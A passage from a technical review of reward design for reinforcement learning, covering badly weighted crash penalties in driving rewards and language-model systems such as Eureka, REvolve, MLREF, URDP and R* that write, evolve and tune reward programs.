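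The weight on damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its actual value, to rank the crash below parking. Even that weight only makes parking better than a trip that is sure to end in a crash. If the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000, one crash has to cancel 9,999 successful trips worth 1003 each, which requires a weight of about 10 million. Few people would arrive at that number by intuition or by adjusting the weight until the driving looks right.

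Another paper, on crossing intersections, has a reward that looks better balanced: −10 for a collision, 1 for getting across and −0.01 per time step. It passes the preference check, with returns of about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. But crossing beats waiting as soon as the chance of success p satisfies

0.8·p − 10.1·(1 − p) > −1

which gives p > 0.835. A car that crashes on nearly one crossing in six should still go. The strictest of the nine rewards accepts a crash about every kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

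The best policy under these rewards may still avoid crashes. Under the CARLA reward, a safe arrival earns the most, so a learner that could always arrive safely would do so. The weights matter when the policy can't avoid every crash and has to trade risk against progress. The estimates also rest on assumed trip lengths and ignore discounting, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where human safety standards don't apply.

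A reasonable argument for low collision penalties is that a policy crashes constantly early in training. With a realistic penalty, staying parked would be its best choice, so it would learn to do that and might never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They didn't test either remedy.

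*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but argues that driving is too complex for people to practically check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour. That seems right for loopholes, which can be anywhere, but it is a weak reason to skip comparing how a reward scores a crash and a parked car.

### Good terms, bad weights

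The CARLA reward covers sensible variables (progress, speed, damage, the pavement and the other lane) but does not weight them sensibly against each other. People also seem to be fairly good at ruling out absurd behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suggest that trial and error had caught any that existed. In the survey, 7 of the 24 practitioners had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (2018) found that reward shaping was effective and natural for expert and non-expert designers, though only with simple learners that store their values in a table.

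Evidence that people choose variables well is weaker than evidence that they weight them badly. Participants in the grid-world study had no variables to choose. Several driving papers also include terms that a careful designer might leave out, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver.

Even an obvious variable can fail to capture what people want. Knox and colleagues consider measuring a taxi's progress as the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway would score the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but they would much rather use the second.

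Weights are hard to choose partly because the terms come in different units, such as metres, seconds, injuries and fines. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. Some outcomes already have a price. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

Weights also interact. Xie and colleagues sampled about 100 combinations of weights for a simulated walking robot with three objectives and trained a policy on each. Performance had many separate peaks across these combinations, though some may be noise from training, so a designer who adjusts one weight at a time can easily get stuck on a low peak. In their system, people supply the reward terms and a test of success, and an algorithm chooses the weights. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka can also improve on a human-written reward when it starts from one.

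### What a human baseline is

Ma and colleagues took their human baselines, one reward program per task, from two benchmark suites with 9 and 20 tasks. They describe these programs as the outcome of expert-level reward engineering because active researchers wrote them for tasks they had designed themselves.

This means the authors were competent, but not necessarily that they tried hard. The comparison doesn't record how many candidates they trained, how long they worked or why they stopped. One author may have spent weeks on a reward, and another may have kept the first version that trained a passable policy. The authors may also have wanted things that the task metric ignores, such as smooth movement or low energy use. A reward that includes terms for these could produce a lower F and still suit its author's purpose better.

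The comparison also favours the human rewards because Ma and colleagues trained every policy with the benchmarks' own settings, which the benchmarks' developers had tuned to make those rewards work well. The ranking of rewards can change with the learner, so a different reward might do better with different settings. A human baseline is therefore a fixed and reproducible reference point, but it doesn't measure what a skilled person could do with a given budget.

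### How long people take

A few studies have timed people doing parts of reward design. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants used sliders to set the parameters of a reward in several grid worlds. Sometimes they had to find one reward for all the worlds, and sometimes they designed one for each world and an algorithm combined them. Designing the rewards separately took significantly less time and gave better results. The study compared two ways of designing by hand, and participants were given the structure of the reward in both.

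*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gave 11 practitioners pairs of ready-made rewards for the food-and-water world and asked them to choose between the two in each pair. The practitioners did not write any rewards themselves. One aim was to test whether a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences would save them time.

No published study appears to give people and an automated search the same robot task and number of training runs, or to record how many hours an expert needs to write a good reward for such a task. Claims that automated search saves designers' time therefore have no measured human time to compare with. The closest thing to a fixed budget for people is the one-hour session run by Booth and colleagues, in which participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards, but they were choosing only four numbers for a very small environment.

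## Language models that write and revise reward code

Automated search for reward programs predates the language models that now do most of it. Niekum, Barto and Spector published *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* in 2010. Genetic programming tests a population of programs and makes new ones by randomly changing the better programs or swapping pieces between them. Singh and colleagues had earlier searched exhaustively over reward values for a few fixed features. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), Niekum and colleagues replaced this exhaustive search with a search over the programs that generate the reward.

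The search used PushGP, whose programs run on a stack. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back. For example, "distance, 2, multiply, negate" computes −2 times the distance. If a mutation replaces "multiply" with "add", the program still runs but computes a different reward, so random edits seldom break a program. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) reports that the search, using a set of simple operators, found better rewards for changing grid worlds, and that these rewards captured features the worlds had in common.

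Ma and colleagues group the work of Niekum and colleagues with two later projects and describe all three as searching only for parameters inside given templates. But Niekum and colleagues had already let the structure vary. They lacked a way to guess which edits make sense. Hazra and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms have a reputation as weak methods because they start from random programs and change them at random. Random changes may be tolerable in a grid world, where a test is quick, but in a robot simulator it takes a full training run to reject each bad idea. A language model can propose from the start that a robot hand should keep its fingertips near the cube.

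### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave a language model a much narrower job than writing a program. They fixed the general form of the reward in advance:

R(s, a) = − Σ wᵢ · nᵢ( rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ) )

Each rᵢ is the difference between a quantity and its target, ψᵢ. The function nᵢ converts this difference to a non-negative number, and wᵢ is a weight. For a robot that should hold its body at height ψ, r is the actual height minus ψ. People wrote the terms, and GPT-4 chose among them and set the weights and targets.

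Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reward in two stages. In the first, it turned an instruction such as "sit down" into a description of the movement by filling in the blanks in a template. In the second, it turned the description into function calls that set the numbers in the reward. When they left out the first stage and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but not for bringing the hand to the handle.

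The system also avoids training runs by using a planner that searches for good actions at every control step and replans as the robot moves. A user therefore sees the result of a reward almost at once and can ask for changes. One user got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four instructions. The system solved about 90% of 17 test tasks, while a version in which GPT-4 called ready-made skills solved 50%.

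Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write a new movement template for each type of robot, and that the templates don't let the reward change over time. The fixed terms make the output more stable but less flexible. The model can select a term and set its numbers, but it can't create a term, change a term's form or add a condition.

Ma and colleagues rebuilt this method for their own tasks and printed one of its programs for the kettle task. The program has six terms, all of which reward closeness. Two are for bringing the kettle's handle and its spout close to the bucket's handle, and four are for bringing each palm and thumb close to the handle it should hold. The program has no way to apply the spout term only after the hands have a grip. The trained policy succeeded 7% of the time.

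However, the rebuilt version was also weaker than the original, which let GPT-4 choose weights and targets. The rebuilt version weighted all terms equally, and on the two-handed tasks GPT-4 could only name pairs of objects. Some of the method's poor results in that comparison may therefore come from the missing weights and targets.

### Eureka, step by step

Eureka dropped the template and had the model write the whole program. One search goes as follows:

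1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines the observations. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task, and general advice on format, but no example rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. The system trains one policy on each program that runs, and scores each policy with the task metric F.
4. It takes the best program of the round and summarises that program's training run in text, a summary that Ma and colleagues call *reward reflection*.
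5. GPT-4 receives the program and the summary and writes 16 revisions.

After five rounds, or at most 80 training runs, the search returns the best program found in any round. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task and generally reported the best result. They used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

The summary is possible because each program must return its terms separately as well as their total, as the formatting advice specifies. The system can then record the average value of every term, along with F, at regular points during training. F alone shows whether a program worked, but not which term was responsible.

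The prompt that accompanies the numbers gives the language model three rules of thumb. The model should rewrite the whole program if the success rate stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes during training, and rescale a term that is much larger than the others.

The three-term Shadow Hand program from earlier shows the kinds of edit that this process produces, with d, m and P(ω) as before:

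| Kind of edit | Early version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a number | exp(−20·d) | exp(−30·d) |
| Changing the form of a term | m | exp(−10·m) |
| Adding a term | no penalty | −P(ω) |

The revision also added weights. These and the first edit change only parameters, while the other two edits change the structure, which the template method could do only by picking another term from its list.

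One of the printed transcripts shows the rules of thumb working fairly well. The task is to make a humanoid run fast, and the program adds exp(v) and exp(h), where v is forward speed and h is torso height. By the last checkpoint, the speed term had reached 204, while the height term had stayed at about 3.3. GPT-4 changed the terms to exp(v/5) and exp(h/10) and added a penalty on energy use. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, but each score comes from a single training run.

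GPT-4 explained the two divisors as a way to balance the terms. At the average values in the log, a small increase in v had added about 36 times as much reward as an equal increase in h. After the edit, it added about five times as much. Both terms became much weaker, but the speed term weakened far more, so the balance did improve.

The second rule is less reliable. In the Shadow Hand log discussed earlier, the reward's only term stayed almost flat while consecutive successes rose about tenfold. By that rule, the learning algorithm was failing to optimise the term, but GPT-4 judged the term mostly adequate and kept it, which was the better decision.

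To save space, Eureka's prompt contains only the latest round's best program and its summary. The next round therefore starts from that program, even if an earlier one scored higher. The earlier program can still be the final output, but the search no longer builds on it.

### What the ablations support

Ma and colleagues first tested Eureka's evolutionary search with an ablation, which removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. They compared two rounds of Eureka with 32 first attempts, which use the same number of training runs, and the two rounds did better on both benchmark suites. Ma and colleagues call the search indispensable, but the test only shows that one round of revision improves results more than 16 further first attempts. They didn't compare all five rounds with 80 first attempts.

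They also removed the values of the individual terms from the feedback and left only F. On the nine Isaac tasks this lowered the average *human-normalised score* by 28.6%. The score is

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on F. A score of 1 matches the human baseline. The loss was generally larger on tasks with many state variables, which fits the idea that more complicated rewards need more detailed feedback. The average should be read with some caution, because a task with a poor human baseline can produce enormous scores. One Eureka program for opening a cabinet scored 11.98.

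Rewards written by GPT-3.5 performed worse than those written by GPT-4 but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. More recent evidence suggests that the choice of language model can matter a great deal. When *MLREF* replaced its usual model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o, the success rate for unscrewing a bottle cap dropped from 99% to 4%.

### Starting from a human's program

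Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka with the human reward in place of the first round's output. They chose several two-handed tasks on which Eureka and the human baseline had compared differently, some good for Eureka and some bad. On every one of them, the search that started from the human program beat both the human program and ordinary Eureka. (Ordinary Eureka itself beat the human baseline on most tasks in their tests.)

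They infer from this that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at building rewards from them. Readers can check what changed in two printed examples.

In the first case, the human reward for the kettle task has a fault that is easy to miss. The bonus for the spout, 0.5 − 2·distance, applies once both hands are close to their handles, but it is negative when the distance is more than 25 centimetres. A policy can therefore lose reward when the second hand gets close enough to trigger the bonus. The training log is consistent with this. The left hand mostly stayed just outside the threshold, and the average bonus was slightly negative at several checkpoints.

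Eureka changed the bonus to 5·(1 − 2·distance), which is positive up to 50 centimetres instead of 25. It also reduced the penalties for the distance between fingers and handles. The success rate rose from 11% to 91% in this one round. GPT-4 had commented only that the bonus was small and the success rate was near zero. As the inference predicts, the revised program reads exactly the same variables as the human-written one.

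The second example is a task in which one hand throws an object to the other. Written in the same form, with x for the distance to the goal and θ for the error in rotation, the two rewards are:

- human: exp(−10·x − 0.2·θ)
- Eureka: exp(−12.5·x − 0.1·θ)

Eureka's edit changed only two numbers, although the code looks different because it splits the formula into two exponentials. Success rose from 33% to 64%. GPT-4's explanation was that the edit made the reward more sensitive to rotation, but halving the coefficient makes it less sensitive.

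This example also complicates the inference, because the human reward may just have been written for a different aim than the task metric measures. The metric counts a success when the object is within three centimetres of the goal, whatever its rotation. The human reward put more weight on rotation, perhaps because its author wanted the object to arrive the right way up.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of the human's choice of variables from that of the rest of the human's program. A search might benefit from any reasonable starting point. A cleaner test would give the model only the list of variables the human used, or start it from a machine-written program of equal quality. The inference is consistent with the driving rewards reviewed earlier, which covered sensible variables but weighted them badly. However, none of this shows how well the benchmark's reward designers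 would have done with the same logs and as many training runs as Eureka had.

It is also doubtful that Eureka's rewards reflect a deeper understanding. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly each one correlated with the human reward for the same task. Most correlations were weak and a few were negative. The researchers suggest that Eureka can discover new design principles that run counter to human intuition.

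One of their examples is a Shadow Hand reward with a correlation of −0.26 and a human-normalised score of 1.45. Its rotation term is exp(−0.5·min(q, 1 − q)), where q is the sum of the products of the two quaternions' entries. Because of the sign ambiguity described earlier, a perfectly placed cube gives q = 1 or q = −1, and a cube turned 180 degrees away gives q = 0. The term works out as follows:

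| Angle from target | If q is positive | If q is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The term rewards bringing the cube closer to the target when q is negative, but when q is positive, a cube that faces the wrong way earns as much as one that is perfectly placed. The expression does not stay between 0 and 1 for negative q, contrary to a comment in the code. The low correlation may well come from a mistake that did not prevent training from working.

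### Keeping a population

Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka isn't really an evolutionary algorithm, because it improves only the best program in each batch of 16 and discards the rest. A discarded program may contain a good term that the best one lacks, and a search that follows only the current best can get stuck. Their system, REvolve, keeps a population of programs divided into 13 groups, called islands, and generates 16 new programs in each of seven generations.

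For each new program, the system picks an island, favouring those with high average scores, and then picks parents from it in the same way. Half the time, GPT-4 changes one term of a single parent (mutation). Otherwise, it combines the best terms of two parents (crossover). The system trains a policy on the result and adds the program to the island if it scores at least the island's average. Occasionally a program moves to another island. A mediocre program can therefore survive long enough for a later crossover to use its terms.

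REvolve also replaces F with human judgement. In each generation, ten people each watched 20 pairs of video clips, chose the behaviour they preferred and ticked what was good or needed work. The system turned the choices into ratings with the Elo method from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a policy rated A should win against one rated B in a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

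The ticked comments went into GPT-4's next prompt. (Eureka can also work with written comments from people.)

A good F can be easier to write than a good reward. A test for whether a cube is on target takes one line, but it is nearly useless as a reward for an untrained robot hand. Hazra and colleagues argue that a search which depends on F is circular, because anyone who could write a good F could write a good reward just as easily. That is plausible for driving, where nobody agrees on a metric, but success is easy to measure in one of their own three tasks, opening a door with a robot hand.

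They compared REvolve with Eureka on driving, humanoid running and door opening, with the same number of candidates. Each system ran once with human feedback and once with automatic statistics. New judges then rated the best policies:

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
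| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The formula above implies that judges should prefer REvolve's driving to Eureka's in about 61% of comparisons when both use human feedback, and to the expert reward's in about 74%. Using a population improved results with both human and automatic feedback. Human feedback also improved both systems, and on the humanoid it made more difference than the population did, since Eureka with human feedback beat REvolve with automatic feedback.

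In a separate test on the driving task, mutation and crossover together worked best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone. This supports the idea that discarded programs contain useful terms. But each generation took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, so Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds, which is too few to be confident about small differences.

The near tie with the human driver also holds only in the original setting. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward to train new policies in two other environments. In heavy traffic, REvolve's policy lasted 135 of 1,000 steps on average. Eureka's lasted 99 and the expert reward's 71, while the human driver completed all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, which no reward program could fix by itself.

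### Choosing the variables

REvolve lets GPT-4 decide which variables a reward should use. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* makes this choice a separate step. In odd-numbered rounds, the model must choose different variables from those in the last round's best program. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the variables and tries new ways to combine them. If the best program scored below the average success rate of 16 first attempts at the task, the system goes back to choosing variables, on the assumption that better formulas won't make up for a poor selection.

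The table of past use mentioned earlier summarizes the whole search. It divides each program's success rate equally among the program's variables and keeps a running total for each variable. A program with a 60% success rate and three variables, for instance, adds 0.2 to each variable's total. The prompt encourages the model to prefer variables with high totals that it has seldom used. The totals are a crude measure because a useless variable gets as much credit as the useful ones in the same program. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, a coding agent can read the full record of past attempts.

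The paper on choosing variables also addresses the problem that a user's task description and the code for F can disagree, which leaves the model working towards the wrong goal. For example, the description of the task DoorCloseInward that Ma and colleagues gave to Eureka gives the goal as opening a closed door, despite the task's name. In the paper's method, a second language model reads both the description and the code and writes a consistent description. The model that designs the reward sees this new description but never the code for F. The new description may still give it information about F that Eureka didn't have, so a fair comparison has to give every method the same description, and the paper includes one that does.

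### Reusing terms

In August 2026 *MLREF* shifted the search from whole programs to a pool of named terms, called modules. Each module has code and a short specification that gives its name, inputs and purpose. A reward is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. Between training runs the language model can add a module, delete one, revise its code, or rewrite both its code and its specification.

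Each round produces three variants of the pool and trains one policy for each. The system discards variants that score well below the best result so far and merges the modules of the rest. If two variants contain different versions of a module, it keeps the one from the better variant. If all three fail, it returns to the previous pool and gives the model feedback on what went wrong. This addresses Eureka's tendency to build on a bad round. In one of the paper's runs on a catching task, Eureka did well in the first round and much worse afterwards.

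The paper compares its method, MLREF, with Eureka and *RF-Agent* (2026), which arranges past candidates in a tree and decides which branch to extend. All three used the same language model and about 80 training runs per task. On the seven tasks the paper groups as locomotion, the average human-normalised score was 3.29 for MLREF, 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On the ten two-handed tasks, the average success rate was 71% for MLREF, 65% for RF-Agent and 66% for Eureka.

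The first of these gains depends heavily on one task. MLREF opened the cabinet 99.7% of the time and RF-Agent 70.1%. The paper doesn't print the human baseline, but a program scored 11.98 on this task in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the baseline there must have been very low. If it was as low in this comparison, the task alone accounts for at least three quarters of MLREF's lead over RF-Agent. Of the two-handed tasks, MLREF had the best result on two, RF-Agent on three and Eureka on five. MLREF's average is higher because it did well on tasks where one or both of the others did badly, which is useful if the aim is to avoid failures.

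The evidence for the pool itself is thin. The paper removed one part of the system at a time and tested the result on three tasks:

| Version | Running (ant robot) | Stacking blocks | Bottle cap | Average, relative to full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12.47 | 31% | 99% | 100% |
| No pool | 11.51 | 9% | 99% | 73% |
| No automatic weights | 11.68 | 4% | 83% | 64% |
| No written analysis | 9.58 | 6% | 64% | 53% |

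Removing the pool reduced performance the least, and nearly all of the drop was on block stacking. The full system's success rate on that task had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across five training runs, so much of the difference could be chance. Performance fell more when the system lost either the automatic weights or the written analysis, in which the model diagnoses the last round before it proposes changes.

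MLREF calculates those weights from two scores for each module. One is based on the weights that the language model proposes, and the other is the correlation between the module's reward and the policy's performance during training, allowing for delays. MLREF combines the two scores, selects the modules with the highest results after adding a bonus for rarely used ones, and uses the combined scores as weights.

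Correlation with performance is a doubtful measure of what a module contributes. In the Shadow Hand log, the rotation term was the entire reward, so all of the policy's progress came from it. But the term stayed nearly flat while performance rose, so it would have received little credit for most of that run. A term that merely rises along with performance, such as a reward for staying upright, could receive more. The language model's own score can offset some of these errors, and the combined weights in the table appear to be better than the model's alone.

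## Tuning the numbers separately from the structure

MLREF leaves only part of the weighting to the language model. In several other systems, the language model sets none of the parameters. The model or a person supplies the structure, and a separate procedure fits the numbers. The main argument for this is that a search scores whole programs, so a sound structure with bad numbers scores badly and the search discards it along with structures that no numbers could fix.

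### One structure, four scores

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* prints four rounds of a Eureka search on the humanoid that has to run fast. The program had the same structure in every round:

R = a·v + exp(−b·|v − v̄|)

Here v is a robot's forward speed, and v̄ is the average speed of all the robot copies the simulator runs in parallel. DeepSeek-V3, the backbone model, included the second term to reward a steady pace. Between rounds it changed only a and b.

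| Round | a | b | Human-normalised score | Lead over the average that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.27 | any |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | above 4.5 m/s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | above 9.9 m/s |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.13 | above 10 m/s |

The last column, calculated here from the formula, suggests why the scores collapsed. It shows how much faster than the others a robot must run before the reward for its extra speed exceeds the penalty for standing out. With a = b = 1, any extra speed increases its reward, but with the later numbers, running slightly faster than the others reduces it. Training reinforces small variations that increase reward, so it would pull the robots towards their common speed, which is close to zero at the start. All of them would get more reward if they sped up together, but training cannot easily produce that joint change.

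If the search had started with the numbers from round 3, the structure would have scored 0.03. Eureka builds only on the best program of each round, so it would almost certainly have dropped this structure, even though the structure can score 2.27 with other numbers.

DeepSeek-V3 handled the numbers poorly in other ways too. In round 2 it halved b and wrote in a comment that it had increased it. In a second printed search, on the Shadow Hand, it adjusted the same two temperatures round after round, raising one of them from 5 to 50, while the score wandered between 0.90 and 1.05. These examples are hand-picked, but there is also a count. Eureka's results got worse during the search in 23% of cases, and in three quarters of those the model had changed only the parameters. (The count is supposedly of the nine Isaac tasks, but the matching figure for the paper's own method is 1%, which can't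 be a share of nine. The percentages probably refer to rounds or runs.)

A numerical optimiser uses a list of the settings it has tried and their scores. Eureka's prompt covers only the latest round, so the language model doesn't have this list, and any optimiser would struggle without it. The evidence therefore counts more against Eureka's prompt than against language models in general. It also comes from a December 2024 model version.

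### Fixing one half of the problem

In an older approach, people write a fixed template for the reward, and an automated search looks only for good weights inside it. Chiang and colleagues and Faust and colleagues did this in 2019 under the name AutoRL.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, did the reverse for tasks in the game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes one function for outcomes, such as success or death, and another for hints along the way. The system keeps only the sign of each:

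R = 1 · sign(outcome) + 0.1 · sign(hint)

So the reward at any step is one of nine values between −1.1 and 1.1. With this restriction, GPT-4 has to specify the situations that a reward covers, but not how large each reward should be. The restriction also prevents a program from giving a larger reward for ten blocks of progress than for one.

Fixed scales don't rule out loitering. By the formula for the hovering gripper, a hint of 0.1 at every step is worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.99, ten times as much as success. An early reward for finding diamonds had a loophole of this kind, and the agent moved back and forth to collect the reward for moving. GPT-4 closed the loophole by changing the structure to reward the agent for reaching places it had not visited.

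### R\*: fitting the numbers to comparisons

Li and colleagues vary both the structure and the numbers, but in separate steps. For the structure, R\* keeps a population of reward programs and divides each one into modules, which are blocks of code with a single function. A language model mutates the programs, and crossover exchanges whole modules between them. According to *MLREF*, the crossover works on the program's abstract syntax tree, which is how a compiler represents code as nested expressions. Cutting at a branch of the tree yields a complete block.

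A module that moves to another program brings its numbers along, and those numbers suited the terms it left behind. A rotation term with a weight of 0.5 may dominate one program and hardly count in another. Crossover therefore makes it more important to refit the parameters, which R\* does as follows:

1. A language model writes several *critic functions*. Each is a short program that compares two trajectory segments, short stretches of recorded behaviour, and returns the better one.
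2. The critics vote on many pairs of segments.
3. R\* keeps the pairs on which at least three of five critics agree and discards the rest.
4. Preference learning adjusts the parameters until the reward program ranks the remaining pairs as the critics did.

Preference learning usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula in REvolve. If R(A) is the total reward that the program gives to segment A, then

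P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

and for a pair in which the critics preferred A, the loss is −log P(A beats B).

Suppose a reward for the Shadow Hand has two terms, w₁·(rotation score) + w₂·(grip score), with w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.3. In segment A, the hand turns the cube most of the way but loosens its grip, and the scores add up to 4 for rotation and 5 for grip. In segment B, it holds the cube still, and the scores add up to 1 for rotation and 9 for grip. The critics prefer A. The program gives A a total of 2.3 and B a total of 2.9, so P(A beats B) is 0.35 and the loss is 1.04.

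A gradient step changes each weight by the step size, times 1 − P, times the difference between the segments in that term. With a step size of 0.05:

- w₁ becomes 0.2 + 0.05 · 0.646 · (4 − 1) ≈ 0.297
- w₂ becomes 0.3 + 0.05 · 0.646 · (5 − 9) ≈ 0.171

After one step, A earns 2.04 and B earns 1.83, which is the right order. P rises to 0.55. The same method can fit a temperature, as long as the reward changes smoothly with it.

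Fitting the parameters doesn't require training a new policy. The loss depends directly on the parameters, unlike the task metric F, so it has a usable gradient. Once the labels exist, thousands of updates take far less computation than one training run.

The result can only be as good as the labels. If each critic were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. Critics written by one language model probably share many mistakes, which makes the gain smaller. The threshold of three filters out nothing unless critics can also call a tie, because at least three of five always agree when each has to choose one of the two segments.

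A more basic difficulty is that confident labels may carry little information about the weights. Suppose segment A is better than B in both rotation and grip. The critics will agree that A is better, but every reward with two positive weights will also rank A higher, so the label contains no information about their ratio. The informative pairs are those in which the hand does better on one term and worse on the other, as in the example above. To label such a pair, a critic has to weigh rotation against grip, which the language model was supposed to be bad at.

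Comparisons between segments of equal length also can't determine a constant that the program adds at every step, because the constant cancels. Such a constant can still change which policy is best if success ends the episode.

On eight manipulation tasks from the Isaac Gym and Dexterity suites, agents learned faster and reached higher final success with R\* than with Eureka. Li and colleagues also report that R\*'s rewards surpassed human-designed ones. They give no figures for these claims in the abstract or lay summary, so readers can't tell from either how much of the gain came from fitting the parameters and how much from evolving the structure. In *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, Liu, Kong and Zhang divide the work similarly, with a language model writing the terms and the system then aligning them with preferences.

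### Bayesian optimisation with a measure of rarity

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (URDP) tunes the numbers by training policies. A language model writes 16 programs per round in an outer loop, and Bayesian optimisation tries several settings of the numbers for each program that passes a filter in an inner loop. URDP calls the terms "components" and their weights "intensities", but in the printed examples it tunes temperatures and leaves the weights unchanged.

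The "uncertainty" in the name is a measure of how rarely the language model writes a term. For each term, URDP counts how many of the 16 programs contain nearly the same one, judging by the text of the code and by its meaning, and computes

U = 1 − count/16

A distance term that appears in 12 programs has U = 0.25, and a term that appears only once has U = 0.94. The reasoning is that a language model has probably learned an answer well if it keeps giving it.

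Grouping similar programs also removes duplicates. In one Eureka batch, two programs for a running ant robot differed only in variable names and comments, and both scored 2.012. URDP trains only one program from each such group. It gives programs with rarer terms more tuning runs, up to ten each.

The surrogate in this Bayesian optimisation is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score f and a margin of error for every untested setting and assumes that nearby settings score alike. The next setting to test is the one with the highest *expected improvement*,

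EI(θ) = E[ max(0, f(θ) − y\*) ]

where θ is the list of numbers and y\* the best score so far. A setting can rank high because the surrogate predicts a good score or because its prediction is very uncertain.

URDP inserts U in two places. When it measures how far apart two settings are, it divides the change in each number by the U of its term. A change of 0.5 then counts as 2 for the common distance term but only 0.53 for the rare one, so the surrogate expects the score to vary quickly with the first number and slowly with the second. URDP also multiplies the expected improvement by

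exp( −Σ Uᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)² )

where θ\* is the best setting so far. This discourages large changes to the numbers of rare terms.

It isn't clear why this should work. How often a language model writes a term depends on the model, while the effect of the term's weight depends on the task. The two uses of U also conflict, because programs with rare terms get extra runs to explore their numbers and then a penalty for exploring them. On the Isaac tasks, URDP matched or beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation with about 80% as many training runs. That is a modest reduction, and most of the benefit of numerical tuning is available without U.

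The main tests covered 35 tasks, with DeepSeek-V3 as the backbone model for every system:

| | Isaac (9 tasks) | Dexterity (20 tasks) | ManiSkill2 (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 1.00 | 46% | 43% |
| Eureka | 1.61 | 47% | 45% |
| URDP | 3.42 | 68% | 79% |
| Training runs, Eureka | 69 | 80 | 99 |
| Training runs, URDP | 40 | 58 | 32 |

The Isaac figures in the first three rows are human-normalised scores, which a single weak baseline can inflate, and the other figures are success rates. On ManiSkill2 the strongest rival was Text2Reward, another system that writes whole programs, with a success rate of 55%. URDP's gain over Eureka on Isaac is stated as 132% but works out to 113% from the printed scores. The reduction in training runs is also smaller than stated. URDP reached its peak with 52% of Eureka's runs if each suite is weighted equally, or 61% if each task is weighted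 equally.

Tuning seems to contribute to these results. Performance fell when the language model set the structure and the numbers together. Performance was also lower than URDP's when a language model tuned the numbers in a separate step. But that model received Eureka-style prompts, so it may have done worse partly because it had no record of past trials. In a fair test, the language model would see every setting and score that the Bayesian optimiser sees.

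In one printed example, a Shadow Hand program, URDP tuned two temperatures from 1.0 to 1.1134, and the human-normalised score rose from 0.93 to 1.17. The program never uses one of the temperatures. Tuning the other changes a reward term by about 0.04 when the cube is one radian off target, while the bonus for success is 100. An edit that small is unlikely to have raised the score by a quarter. The best of several training runs usually beats the first, even when the numbers make no difference. If chance variation between runs is normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

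URDP also does less tuning than its design suggests. On Isaac, it used about 40 training runs over 2.5 rounds, or 16 per round, one for every program the language model wrote. Unless the filter removes most of these programs, each gets only a few settings, which is very little data for a surrogate.

The separation isn't complete either. URDP's prompt instructs the language model not to adjust the numbers, but also includes Eureka's tip that the model must rescale any term much larger than the rest.

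### MORSE: weighting terms that people wrote

MORSE, a system by Xie and colleagues, finds weights for hand-written terms without a language model. These weights may vary with the robot's state.

An inner loop trains the policy on the weighted sum. At intervals, an outer loop adjusts the weights to make success more likely. It can use a gradient because it asks a narrower question than how the reward affects F over a whole training run, namely how a policy that has already converged would shift if a weight changed slightly:

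dJ/dw = dJ/dθ · dθ\*/dw

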